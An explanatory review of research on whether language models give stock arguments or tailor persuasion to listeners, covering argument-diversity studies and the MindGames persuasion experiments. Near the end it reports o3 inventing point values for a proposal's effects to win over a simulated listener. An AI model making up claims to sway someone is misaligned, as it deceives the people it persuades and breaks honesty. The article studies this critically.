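# Stock Arguments and Tailored Persuasion in Large Language Models

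## What are stock arguments, and what does tailoring mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them for essays, advice and arguments. In several studies with human participants, models have matched or beaten human persuaders. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to how the person reaches decisions. A persuader can give the reasons people usually give on a topic, or choose reasons to fit the listener.

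### One topic, three listeners

Suppose a language model has to persuade three people to eat less meat. Ruth keeps rescued hens and cares about animal welfare. Owen worries about the climate. Dilip has no strong views on either, but he wants dinner ready within half an hour of getting home. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They say it helps someone promoting a vegan diet to know whether the listener values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking.

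One reply would do for all of them: "Most of us eat more meat than we need. Cutting down is good for your heart, and you don't have to become a vegetarian. Try one meat-free day a week." It is a reasonable thing to say, and it would be just as reasonable to say it to a stranger. A persuader who knew the three of them could do something else:

- To Ruth: "Start with chicken. A family that roasts one every Sunday gets through fifty birds a year, and most of those birds live in crowded sheds."
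- To Owen: "Start with beef. Livestock produces about 12% of the greenhouse gases that people cause, and cattle account for 62% of that."
- To Dilip: "Keep some tinned chickpeas in the cupboard. They're already cooked, so a curry takes fifteen minutes and you have no meat to defrost."

Owen's figures come from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, as reported in Manila Bulletin's *Livestock produces 12% of human greenhouse gases* (2023). Ruth and Owen get conflicting advice. Owen might well replace beef with chicken, since poultry accounts for only 9% of livestock emissions, but that is the one swap Ruth would want to avoid.

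### Definitions

A stock argument is one that people commonly make for a position and that a speaker could give to anyone. The reply about the heart is an example. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) tested how much of a debate a short list of such arguments covers. They collected about 7,000 short arguments from crowd workers on 28 controversial topics. For each side of a topic, a professional debater who had not seen those arguments had ten minutes to write down points, then kept at most seven, choosing the ones that crowd workers were most likely to think of. Annotators matched 72.5% of the crowd's arguments to the debater's list. Another 4.7% clearly matched no point on it, and the annotators disagreed about the rest. In favour of banning homeschooling, 61 arguments made the point that children need school to develop social skills, three times as many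 as made the next most common point. These results show that people have stock arguments too, though longer writing may well vary more, because the crowd workers wrote little more than a sentence each and the researchers had already removed weak arguments.

*Reducing meat consumption* reports a German survey that gives a fair idea of the stock arguments for eating less meat. Of 2,438 people who already avoided meat at least occasionally, 87% chose health as a motive, 78% chose the climate and environment, and 69% chose animal welfare. On average they picked three of the six motives offered, so a real Owen probably cares about more than the climate.

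Stock arguments can appear at two levels of an essay. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates the main argument, which is the overall claim an essay defends, from its sub-arguments, which are the reasons and evidence that support it. Ruth, Owen and Dilip all hear the same main argument, that they should eat less meat, but the sub-arguments differ.

Tailoring means choosing an argument's content based on what a particular listener believes, knows or values. The term comes from research on health communication. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* (Sainsbury, Walburn and colleagues, 2020) quotes that field's usual definition, by Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman. On that definition, a tailored message is aimed at "one specific person", is based on characteristics of that person that matter for the outcome, and requires an individual assessment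 of that person.

The word "because" in the definition means that a tailored reply would have been different if the listener had been different. A long reply that covers health, animals, emissions, grocery bills and quick recipes has something in it for Ruth, Owen and Dilip, but it isn't tailored to them, because a fourth person would have received the same list.

Personalisation is giving a model information about the listener, whether or not its arguments then change. A model can receive a full page about Owen and still give him the same argument about his heart. Microtargeting is sending people different political messages based on data about them. Researchers define personalisation and tailoring in different ways. In *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024) collected 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of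 personalisation from published work and interviews with experts, and some contradict each other. Some researchers count inserting the user's name as personalisation, while others require the content itself to be relevant, for example by giving arguments for eating fruit only to people who say they eat none.

### What can pass for tailoring

An argument can be on topic without suiting the listener. Cattle emissions are on topic, for example, but Dilip will not care about them. Staying on topic does help persuade people, which can make it harder to compare how well models tailor their arguments. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that in one large human study, the advantage of bigger models mostly disappeared once the analysis accounted for basics such as staying on topic. A model may seem better at tailoring its arguments when it is only better at staying on topic.

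Changing the tone or reading level isn't tailoring either. Putting the heart-health reply into shorter words, or adding a joke and Dilip's name, doesn't change its reasons. Models do adjust their manner to the conversation. In the everyday conversations audited for *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), compliments were 16.4 percentage points more common when users told anecdotes, and appeals to evidence were 11.8 points more common when users asked factual questions. But the user's style had fairly little influence compared with the topic and the choice of model, and a compliment could go to anyone who tells an anecdote.

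Messages can also be written for demographic groups. Health researchers call communication targeted when it is written for a subgroup whose members share some characteristic, and tailored when it is written for an individual; *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* briefly explains the difference. Language models readily produce a crude form of targeting. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for pairs of persuasive texts, with requests that differed only in the recipient's gender. One request was for a message inviting a sibling to learn a language together. For a brother, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote about careers, travel and taking on a challenge. For a sister, it wrote about spending quality time together. The model knew only each sibling's gender, so this is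 targeting, though it is easy to mistake for tailoring because the reasons change along with the tone. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, found a similar split in climate messages from three models. Messages for men and young people were more assertive, while those for women and older people were warmer and more hedged.

Group data can still help. In *Reducing meat consumption*, the youngest people chose the climate more often than any other motive, and older people were more likely than the young to choose health, so guessing from age would be better than not guessing at all. But the guess could be wrong for Owen, who may be seventy. Even a fuller profile can miss what matters to a person. In *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents*, Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues (2025) simulated two listeners. One was an open-minded young woman with a high income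 in a city, who was supposedly easy to persuade. The other was a conservative older man with a low income in the countryside, who was supposedly hard to persuade. Their profiles include values and personality as well as demographics, but a persuader couldn't learn from either one that Dilip is short of time in the evening.

Tailoring is hardest to identify when the model is replying to an objection the listener has just stated. Suppose Dilip complains that he has no time to cook, and the model answers with the chickpeas. That may be tailoring, or it may be a stock answer that anyone who raised the objection would get. The model's next arguments are a better indication. If it builds the rest of its case around speed, rather than going straight on to heart disease and emissions, it has used the remark as evidence about Dilip.

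An argument that answers objections in advance isn't necessarily tailored either. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an argument-writing system with an explicit model of its audience's values and likely objections, which earlier systems had left implicit. The system builds this model from the proposition, the side it has to argue and an analysis of its input. Unless that input describes a particular person, the system rebuts the objections a likely reader would have.

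### Whether tailoring makes an argument better

A stock argument can be a good one. The health case for eating less meat is common partly because many people care about their health. Moore and colleagues point out that a rehearsed argument can be compelling even to a listener who thinks it through.

Tailoring an argument does not always produce a demonstrable gain. The review *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour* includes a 2016 experiment by Arndt on eating meat. Some participants read a paragraph about how their own meat-eating affected the thing they valued, which could be their health, finances or appearance, animal welfare or the environment. Others read about all five, and a control group read nothing. Afterwards the tailored group intended to eat an average of 1.70 servings of meat a day, compared with 2.57 for the group that read about all five and 2.63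 for the controls. The averages favoured tailoring, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.19). With around 40 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit.

*Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (2008) describes the results of tailoring in health communication as "generally positive but not consistently so". The meta-analyses that Sainsbury and colleagues review mostly favour tailoring. In one, on printed materials, messages tailored only to people's behaviour had the weakest effects, and those also tailored to psychological factors behind that behaviour had larger effects.

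### Training, theory of mind and measurement

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, which will contain the usual arguments on most topics many times. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example conversations. Developers may also use a reward model, a second model that scores candidate answers, to favour the kind of answer they want.

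Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour through beliefs, desires and other mental states. Psychologists often test it by telling a child a story in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking. They then ask where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "the basket" may have understood that Sally holds a false belief, or may just know that people look for things where they last saw them. Partly for that reason, Moore and colleagues study planning theory of mind, a more demanding ability that involves using a causal model of someone's mental states to plan how to change them. A persuader with this ability would notice that it does not know what Dilip cares about, ask him, work out that a fast recipe would remove his reason for cooking meat, and suggest one.

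A tailored reply is not, on its own, evidence of theory of mind. Health researchers have long used programs with fixed if-then rules to tailor messages, and a rule that pairs "short of time" with "tinned chickpeas" would produce a suitable reply for Dilip.

Researchers commonly measure persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after they read a message or talk to a model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Because opinions can shift for other reasons, they also included a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, in percentage points. If people who talked to a model about meat average 58 afterwards and the control group averages 50, the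 effect is 8 points. That figure covers the whole conversation, so researchers can't tell from it which argument persuaded people or whether the argument suited the person who heard it.

### Ability, habit and effect

A model that gives Dilip the reply about his heart may be unable to tailor its argument, or it may be able to but not do so unless asked. Someone could test this by describing his evenings to the model and telling it to use the description. A model that can tailor would then give the reply about chickpeas, while one that can't would still give the reply about his heart. The difference matters because a better prompt could fix a habit of not tailoring. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 20% of persuasion games by default and 60% after seeing an example of a successful game, in which the persuader asked about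 the listener's mental states. This suggests that its poor default performance was at least partly due to habit.

Tailoring an argument does not necessarily make it much more persuasive. Dilip might agree with the chickpea reply no more than he would have with the other one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 demographic and political data about individual readers and found no statistically significant overall difference in persuasiveness between its microtargeted and generic messages. Hackenburg offered two plausible explanations, both consistent with the result: microtargeting through text may be a weak strategy, or GPT-4 may be bad at it. Hackenburg and colleagues later estimated the average gain from personalisation at 0.43 percentage points, but this too measured the effect of giving models information, which is not the same as the effect of a well-tailored argument.

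### The retrieval hypothesis

Moore and colleagues suggest in a discussion section that models may fall back on stock arguments. In their MindGames experiments, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, had to persuade a listener to support one of three policy proposals. It did well with human listeners while stating many facts and asking few questions. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to associate long, informative answers with reward. o3 may also "retrieve familiar arguments statistically associated with the discussion topic" instead of fitting its points to what the listener believes or wants. For example, a model might recycle arguments for action on AI policy.

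They did not test this directly. They counted the facts o3 stated and the questions it asked, but did not compare its arguments with the ones people usually make on those topics, or check whether it would have given a different listener the same arguments. The hypothesis is also compatible with the explanation about long answers, since a model could have learned both to say a lot and to fill the space with familiar material.

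"Retrieve" is a loose word for what the model would be doing. Training has made some continuations more likely than others once a topic comes up, but a language model does not normally look arguments up in a list. The hypothesis also combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the arguments come from an association with the topic, and the second is that the listener makes no difference to them. If Ruth, Owen and Dilip all got the reply about their hearts, that would support the second claim. It would not show where the argument came from, since a model might also choose the health argument by reasoning that nearly everybody wants to stay well.

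## How varied are the arguments that models give on a topic?

If language models fall back on familiar arguments, different models asked the same question should often give the same answer. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing 23,381 essays by models with about 1,500 that people wrote on the same questions. They use the term "argument collapse" for the tendency of separately built models to return to the same few plausible arguments.

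### The essays

The human essays come from two American publications. Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, put a question to several invited writers, whose answers had a median length of 352 words. The researchers used 195 of its debates, which contain 1,039 essays. They added 61 forums from Boston Review, a magazine that runs a lead essay alongside commissioned replies. The 448 replies have a median length of 1,150 words. The researchers left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models wrote years after most of the people did.

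Five models wrote on the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. None of them could search the web. The researchers prompted them in three ways:

- Question only: the model received the debate question and nothing else, in a fresh request for each essay.
- Diversity: the model wrote a whole set of essays at once, with instructions to vary the claims, reasons and structure as widely as possible.
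- Position-guided: the model received the question and an anonymised sketch of one human writer, giving that person's main argument, background and tone. It then wrote an essay from that person's point of view.

### Counting unique arguments

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument and sub-arguments from each essay. It then labelled pairs of arguments from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Pairs labelled equivalent or strongly overlapping counted as matches.

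Two essays on overfishing matched because both urged shoppers to demand species that are less damaging to catch, though one also called for regulation. Two essays on veganism did not match, although both doubted that the diet suits everyone. One said that a well-planned vegan diet is healthy for most people, and the other said that biology makes the diet unsuitable for some.

Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand to check whether these judgements were reliable. They chose the same label out of four for 72% of the pairs, and agreed on whether the arguments matched for 90%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for the exact label and 0.80 for match or no match. Gemini's match decisions were the same as each researcher's 93% of the time, so it was about as reliable as a second person, at least on main arguments.

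An argument is unique if it matches no other argument from its own group in the same debate, where the group is either the people or the models. A bigger group gives every argument more chances of being repeated. To make groups comparable, the researchers calculate the share of arguments that would be unique in a random sample of *m* arguments:

$$U_m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C(n-1-d_i,\; m-1)}{C(n-1,\; m-1)}$$

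Here *n* is the number of arguments in the group, *d_i* is the number of other arguments that argument *i* matches, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from a set of *a*. The fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches.

Suppose five people write in favour of eating less meat. Two argue from health, one from the climate, one from animal welfare and one from cost. Three of the five arguments appear only once in this sample, so the rate of unique arguments is 60%.

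In samples of three, the climate, welfare and cost arguments are still unique whenever they appear. A health argument is unique only if the sample doesn't include the other health argument. The four remaining arguments form six possible pairs to fill the other two places, and three of those pairs leave out the other health argument, so each health argument has a 3/6 chance of being unique. The rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 80%. The same five people look more varied in a smaller sample, so *m* must be the same for people and models. For main arguments, Kim and colleagues set *m* at five, or at the number of human writers if there were fewer.

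### Main arguments

The models repeated one another far more than the people did. These are the unique rates when the models received only the question:

| Arguments compared | Human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, 195 New York Times debates | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, 61 Boston Review forums | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six recent Boston Review forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
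| Sub-arguments, 16 New York Times debates | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Sub-arguments, 16 Boston Review forums | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One New York Times debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models gave essentially the same argument, that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease and give up the anxious pursuit of sterility that marketing encourages. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about the obsession's 19th-century origins, how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or purification rituals as a search for the sacred.

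The models' answer in that debate is sensible and typical. Across the New York Times debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched something that at least one human writer had said. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. Some questions lend themselves to a balanced answer. When asked what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five models named the same gain (more modern government services) and the same loss (weaker democratic accountability), but the question's wording practically requires one of each.

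The 3.4% figure is based on every human essay but only one main argument per model, chosen to represent everything the model wrote on the question. This leaves out any unusual essays the model produced. The figure therefore shows that the models' typical arguments coincide, not that only 3.4% of their essays said anything distinctive.

The human writers were not a random sample either. Editors invited them, and editors organising a debate look for people who disagree. Bar-Haim and colleagues' analysis of crowd workers' arguments about homeschooling gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Arguments for a ban mostly made one of four points, and arguments against it one of six. If arguments that make the same point count as matches, the unique-rate formula gives about 24% for five arguments from the side that wants a ban and about 58% for five from both sides. Drawing from both sides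 therefore more than doubles the rate, even though the writers are no more original. Even the one-sided rate is well above 3.4%, however, so the choice of writers probably does not explain the whole gap.

### Asking for variety

Models can give more varied arguments when asked to. With the diversity prompt, the share of a model's main arguments that were unique among its own essays ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. The human rate was 61.9%. Some of the sameness therefore reflects the models' default behavior, not a limit on what they can produce.

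But the new arguments often differed from the ones people had made. A typical model recovered about half of the distinct human arguments in a New York Times debate, ranging from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. Together, the five models recovered 73.9%. They found 98.1% of the arguments made by several people, but only 67.8% of those made by one person. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models raised the point about handwashing education, but only one raised the point about religious ritual.

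In the reverse comparison, 48% to 60% of each model's arguments under the diversity prompt matched at least one human argument in the debate. Even with this prompt, all five models made the same argument in a debate on whether veganism is good for everyone. They argued that it can't be until plant-based food is accessible and affordable for all, which none of the six human writers said. One of those writers argued for eating less meat because the quality and safety of industrial animal products are declining, an argument no model made.

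Recovering half of the human arguments may be a better result than it sounds, because 100% is not a realistic standard. A second panel of invited writers would also miss some of the first panel's arguments, particularly those that only one writer made.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the models were remembering the published debates. They looked at the six most recent Boston Review forums, from May 2025 to February 2026, and found the same pattern, with 84.0% of the human arguments being unique compared with 35.6% of the models'. The diversity prompt recovered 53.8% of the human arguments. This is a small check. All six forums appeared after the end of Gemini's training data, but only one or two did for GPT and one for Claude, and the makers of DeepSeek and MiniMax don't disclose their cutoffs. The check also tests only for memory of particular forums. A model that has never seen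 a forum may still have encountered the usual arguments on its subject many times in training, and the retrieval hypothesis is about that kind of familiarity.

### Reasons for a shared claim

To compare only the sub-arguments, Kim and colleagues selected 16 New York Times debates in which all five models and at least three people made the same main argument. Of the people's sub-arguments, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The diversity prompt raised the models' rate to 22.9%.

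These rates depend heavily on how similar two reasons must be to count as a match. If only equivalent sub-arguments count, 94.9% of people's sub-arguments and 60.6% of models' are unique. The models usually gave closely related reasons rather than rewording the same one.

The reasons also differed in kind. Gemini compared sets of sub-arguments without being told which were human, and found that people tended to discuss a particular case or measure, while models tended to give general principles. In a debate on cybersecurity, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software patching, while MiniMax wrote that security failures "create significant externalities". On maternal care, DeepSeek called for "a continuum of support", a general phrase that is hard to disagree with and does not clearly rule anything out.

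Reasons this general can even support both sides. Across 26 debates, pairs of essays that took strong, opposite positions shared an average of 12.7% of their sub-arguments when models wrote them and 6.5% when people did. The models' essays were also more uniform in structure. In the New York Times debates, they went straight from a supporting paragraph to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people's essays.

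Kim and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour safe, widely acceptable answers, and the automatic evaluators they tried did tend to prefer common arguments.

### Commonplaces and talking points

People have long reused arguments deliberately. Aristotle listed 28 *topoi*, general patterns for building arguments, and Cicero made the systematic search for arguments the first of his five parts of rhetoric. Competitive debaters with only a few minutes to prepare on a subject they know little about draw on commonplaces, which are arguments that suit many different topics. One commonplace is that banning a product creates a black market, which makes the product more dangerous and attracts criminals. Debaters can use it to oppose a ban on pornography or to support legalising the organ trade.

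Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019) tried to list these commonplaces in *Argument Invention from First Principles*. They defined 37 themes, each with a claim on either side, and found at least one relevant theme for 87% of 689 debate motions. Most themes were fairly narrow, but two very general ones each covered nearly a third of the motions. Annotators also found at least one of the claims in 87% of 184 recorded speeches by debaters, although it was nearly always implicit. Without the three most general themes, that share fell to 62%.

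Each of Bar-Haim and colleagues' lists contains points on a single topic, unlike a commonplace, which works across topics. Researchers now use models to write such lists. For *ArgCMV* (2025), GPT-4o mini extracted the main points from debates on Reddit. Two people who checked about 130 arguments each found that it had missed a point in roughly one in six. Researchers could directly test whether models give the usual arguments by listing what people commonly say on a topic and counting how much of a model's case is on the list.

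The closest thing to that test comes from American rulemaking, in which federal agencies publish proposed regulations and anyone can comment. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how they would change the proposals in 558 rulemakings and compared their answers with 43,371 distinct claims from real comments. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a human one. Another 55–63% addressed a subject raised in the comments but made a point that no commenter had made.

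That looks very different from the 77% overlap in the New York Times debates. Part of the reason must be that an essay's broad claim is easier to match than a claim about one provision of a regulation. The models also made a different kind of objection. Procedural claims made up 60.3% of GPT-5 mini's claims, compared with 15.7% of the human ones. The model rarely argued from values (4.5% against 26.6%) or from experience (0.8% against 5.8%). It suggested changes to the proposal in 85.9% of its claims and opposed it in 5.1%, while people opposed it in 30.4% of theirs.

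Procedural objections, such as a request for clearer definitions, would suit almost any regulation. So the models may have been relying on something like commonplaces, which fit many topics, rather than on the arguments people usually make about the topic, as the retrieval hypothesis would predict. The comparison can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the human claims that the models did match were common or rare. Spangher and colleagues merged near-identical letters from organised campaigns, so a point that thousands of people sent in could count only once.

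### Sameness outside debate essays

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of requests, including mottos, product descriptions and metaphors. They collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a page about wealth and success.

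A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how answers with different ideas score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but less than the original figures suggest.

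The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the answers from 43 of the original models by content and found that 90.2% used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just reflect what people write. Neither team had usable human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them. *Argument Collapse* is better evidence on this point because it includes human essays on the same questions, and those from the New York Times predate chatbots.

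Newer models seem to give more varied answers, at least in the facts they state. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics and split the answers into 70 million claims. They measured variety by the effective number of claims, where a score of 1,000 means the answers were as varied as 1,000 equally common claims. Scores rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, 2,621, but the top pages of a Google search scored at least 3,110. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

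Some of the similarity is in the persuasive techniques that models use. *Spontaneous Persuasion* audited five models in 6,000 simulated conversations, using everyday questions taken from Reddit. An appeal to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' turns, compared with 22.6% of the top Reddit comments on the same posts. The mix of techniques changed little across 15 styles of user reply, but it varied more by topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of turns about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. These figures don't measure how varied the arguments themselves are, since a model could appeal to logic with two users and give them entirely different reasons.

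People who write with a model may end up sounding alike too. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more similar because the model had suggested similar things to different users. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy use of a model shifted essays from arguing for or against a position towards neutrality. It also found that when models edited finished essays, their edits moved the text in the same direction whichever model was used.

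### A different writer, but no listener

Kim and colleagues did not tell the models who would read the essays. Ruth, Owen and Dilip might all read the same newspaper, so its columnists can't tailor their arguments to any one of them. If each of the five models chose the argument with the widest appeal, they could reasonably all choose the same one. The similarity of their arguments shows a narrow repertoire, but it doesn't show whether the models would have adapted if they had been told something about the reader.

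Variety also would not show that models can tailor their arguments to the reader. A model that picked its reasons at random would have a high unique rate, but it might still give Dilip an argument about cattle that doesn't suit him.

The position-guided essays are a little more relevant to the question, because the models received information about a person. When five models wrote as the same person, only 6.8% of their sub-arguments were unique, so they followed that information closely, or at least in similar ways. When one model wrote as several different people, an average of 18.4% were unique, ranging from 15.3% for GPT to 22.2% for MiniMax. For the real writers, the figure was 41.0%.

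The models' reasons therefore varied much less across the writer sketches than reasons vary across real writers. The sketches also did not bring the models' reasons closer to the human ones overall: the overlap between the models' sub-arguments and people's was 42.9% with the sketches and 43.8% without them. However, the sketches gave the models little information to base different reasons on. A short biography may include that someone is a retired police officer but not what convinced them. The writers in these debates shared a main argument, so their sketches differed mainly in background and tone.

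Spangher and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to comment as one of seven kinds of stakeholder, such as a labour union or an industry group. The share of the models' claims that matched human claims changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Most models covered more of the human claims, mainly because they wrote three to six times as many of their own. Both experiments described the speaker, but tailoring depends on the listener. A test of tailoring has to keep the speaker and the position fixed while changing the listener.

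## Do models find out what a listener thinks before they argue?

A persuader will tell Dilip about tinned chickpeas only if it knows that he is short of time. A model that has just started talking to him doesn't know this, so it has to ask him or pick up on something he says. Moore and colleagues designed their MindGames experiments to test whether persuaders do this. The listeners differ in what they know and what they want, so a persuader that makes the same case to all of them will usually lose.

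### How the game works

The persuader and the listener discuss three policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. In one scenario the proposals are about developing language models, and the attributes are safety and control, development speed, and public trust. The other scenarios are about settlements on the Moon, ocean energy, education, and whether a school should stop serving meat.

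The persuader knows all nine facts and has eight messages, of up to 300 characters each, to persuade the listener to choose a particular proposal. The listener doesn't know four of the facts at first. The listener likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. An increase in something it likes scores +1 and a decrease scores −1, and the signs are reversed for something it dislikes. The listener adds up the effects it knows about and chooses the proposal with the highest total.

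Two of the missing facts help the persuader's case and two hurt it. The researchers chose the effects so that the listener initially favours one proposal, would switch to the persuader's after hearing only the helpful facts, and would choose the third proposal after hearing all the facts.

In Moore and colleagues' example, the persuader wants A and the listener starts with C. The listener likes development speed, safety and control, and public trust. The persuader should therefore disclose that A increases speed and that C decreases safety and control, but not that B increases speed and public trust. The table gives one set of effects that fits this example.

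| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust | Score at the start | After the two helpful facts | After all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Increases (unknown at first) | No effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect | Increases (unknown at first) | Increases (unknown at first) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Decreases (unknown at first) | No effect | Increases | 1 | 0 | 0 |

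Praising A is not enough to change the listener's choice. If the persuader discloses only that A increases speed, A and C tie at 1, and the listener keeps its original choice when there is a tie.

In Experiment 1 the listener is a computer program called a rational bot. It accepts every fact it hears and answers every question about what it knows or likes, but it never volunteers anything. GPT-4o reads each of the persuader's messages and labels any disclosures (facts about a proposal) and appeals (questions about what the listener knows or values). The bot then repeats the facts or answers the question. If a message contains neither, the bot sends a standard reply saying that it is perfectly rational and will answer questions. Rhetoric has no effect on the bot, which scores public trust as +1, 0 or −1 even if the persuader calls it priceless.

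In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values and could win with a single well-chosen message, but in the hidden condition it has to ask the listener for that information.

### Winning by luck

A persuader who disclosed facts at random would occasionally win. Two of the nine facts help, two do harm and five make no difference. Suppose the persuader makes *n* disclosures and picks each one at random, so that it may repeat itself. It wins if it states both helpful facts and neither harmful one. (This is slightly strict: in the table above, one harmful fact would only bring B level with A.)

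With nine facts to choose from each time, there are 9^*n* equally likely sequences of disclosures, and 7^*n* of them contain no harmful fact. Of those, 6^*n* leave out a particular helpful fact. Subtracting 6^*n* twice, once for each helpful fact, takes away the 5^*n* sequences with neither helpful fact twice, so adding 5^*n* corrects the total. The chance of winning is therefore:

$$P = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

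The chance of winning is 2.5% with two disclosures. It peaks at 7.5% with six, then falls to 3.4% with twelve and 0.6% with twenty, because a persuader who keeps talking will eventually mention something harmful. A persuader who discloses all nine facts is certain to lose. The researchers used a more generous figure of 10% as chance for the statistical tests in Experiment 1.

### Experiment 1

OpenAI's o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The researchers compared it with 124 people who played 401 games for an earlier study and earned an extra dollar for each win.

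| Persuader and condition | Games won | Appeals per game | Disclosures per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| People, revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When o3 could not see what the listener thought, it did no better than chance. By the formula, a persuader who made five random disclosures would win 7.4% of games. People made about half as many disclosures, and two or three random ones would win only 2–5% of games. People won 29%, so they must often have known which facts to give.

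The revealed games show that o3 can tailor what it says when it is given facts about a listener, though it did not reliably find out about the listener for itself. It disclosed only a little less than in the hidden games but won about ten times as often, so it must have chosen its facts much better. People did no better with the same information. Their success rate fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. They may have found it hard to keep track of everything.

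The model asked nearly five questions per hidden game, but that count doesn't show whether it asked them before it argued, or what it did with the answers.

### A game that o3 lost

Moore and colleagues published a dialogue from one of the hidden games. o3 has to win a bot's support for proposal A, which speeds up the development of language models, raises public trust in them, and reduces safety and control. The bot, whose preferences are hidden from o3, dislikes fast development, public trust, and safety and control, so the only thing it would like about A is the reduction in safety and control.

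The model opens by recommending A for its speed and its effect on public trust, and says that B would slow development and C would damage trust. Under the bot's scoring, this puts A at −2 and raises B and C. The game is already lost, because the effect on safety can raise A only to −1, while B, which increases safety and has no effect on trust, can't fall below 0.

o3 makes the same case in its next two messages. The bot replies that it prefers B and C to A, and o3 then asks for the first time, in its fourth message, whether the bot counts more speed and more trust as pluses. The bot answers that it dislikes both. o3 still recommends A for those two effects, arguing that faster progress would bring regulation and lower prices sooner, and that higher public trust would mean more scrutiny.

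This might have been reasonable to try with a human listener, since people sometimes change their minds about something they dislike when they hear that it leads to something they want. The bot can't change its mind this way because its likes and dislikes are fixed.

o3 does eventually adapt. In its sixth message it mentions safety for the first time, and it learns that the bot dislikes that as well. It then presents the reduction in safety as A's great advantage. To make the total come out right, it tells the bot that the change in safety is worth about ten points and the other changes about three each. These sizes are invented, and they make no difference to the bot.

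In a revealed game on the same scenario, o3 opened very differently. It said that A reduces safety and control while B and C expand them, and it dismissed the rise in public trust as a minor trade-off. It lost that game too, but it had chosen its opening argument for this listener.

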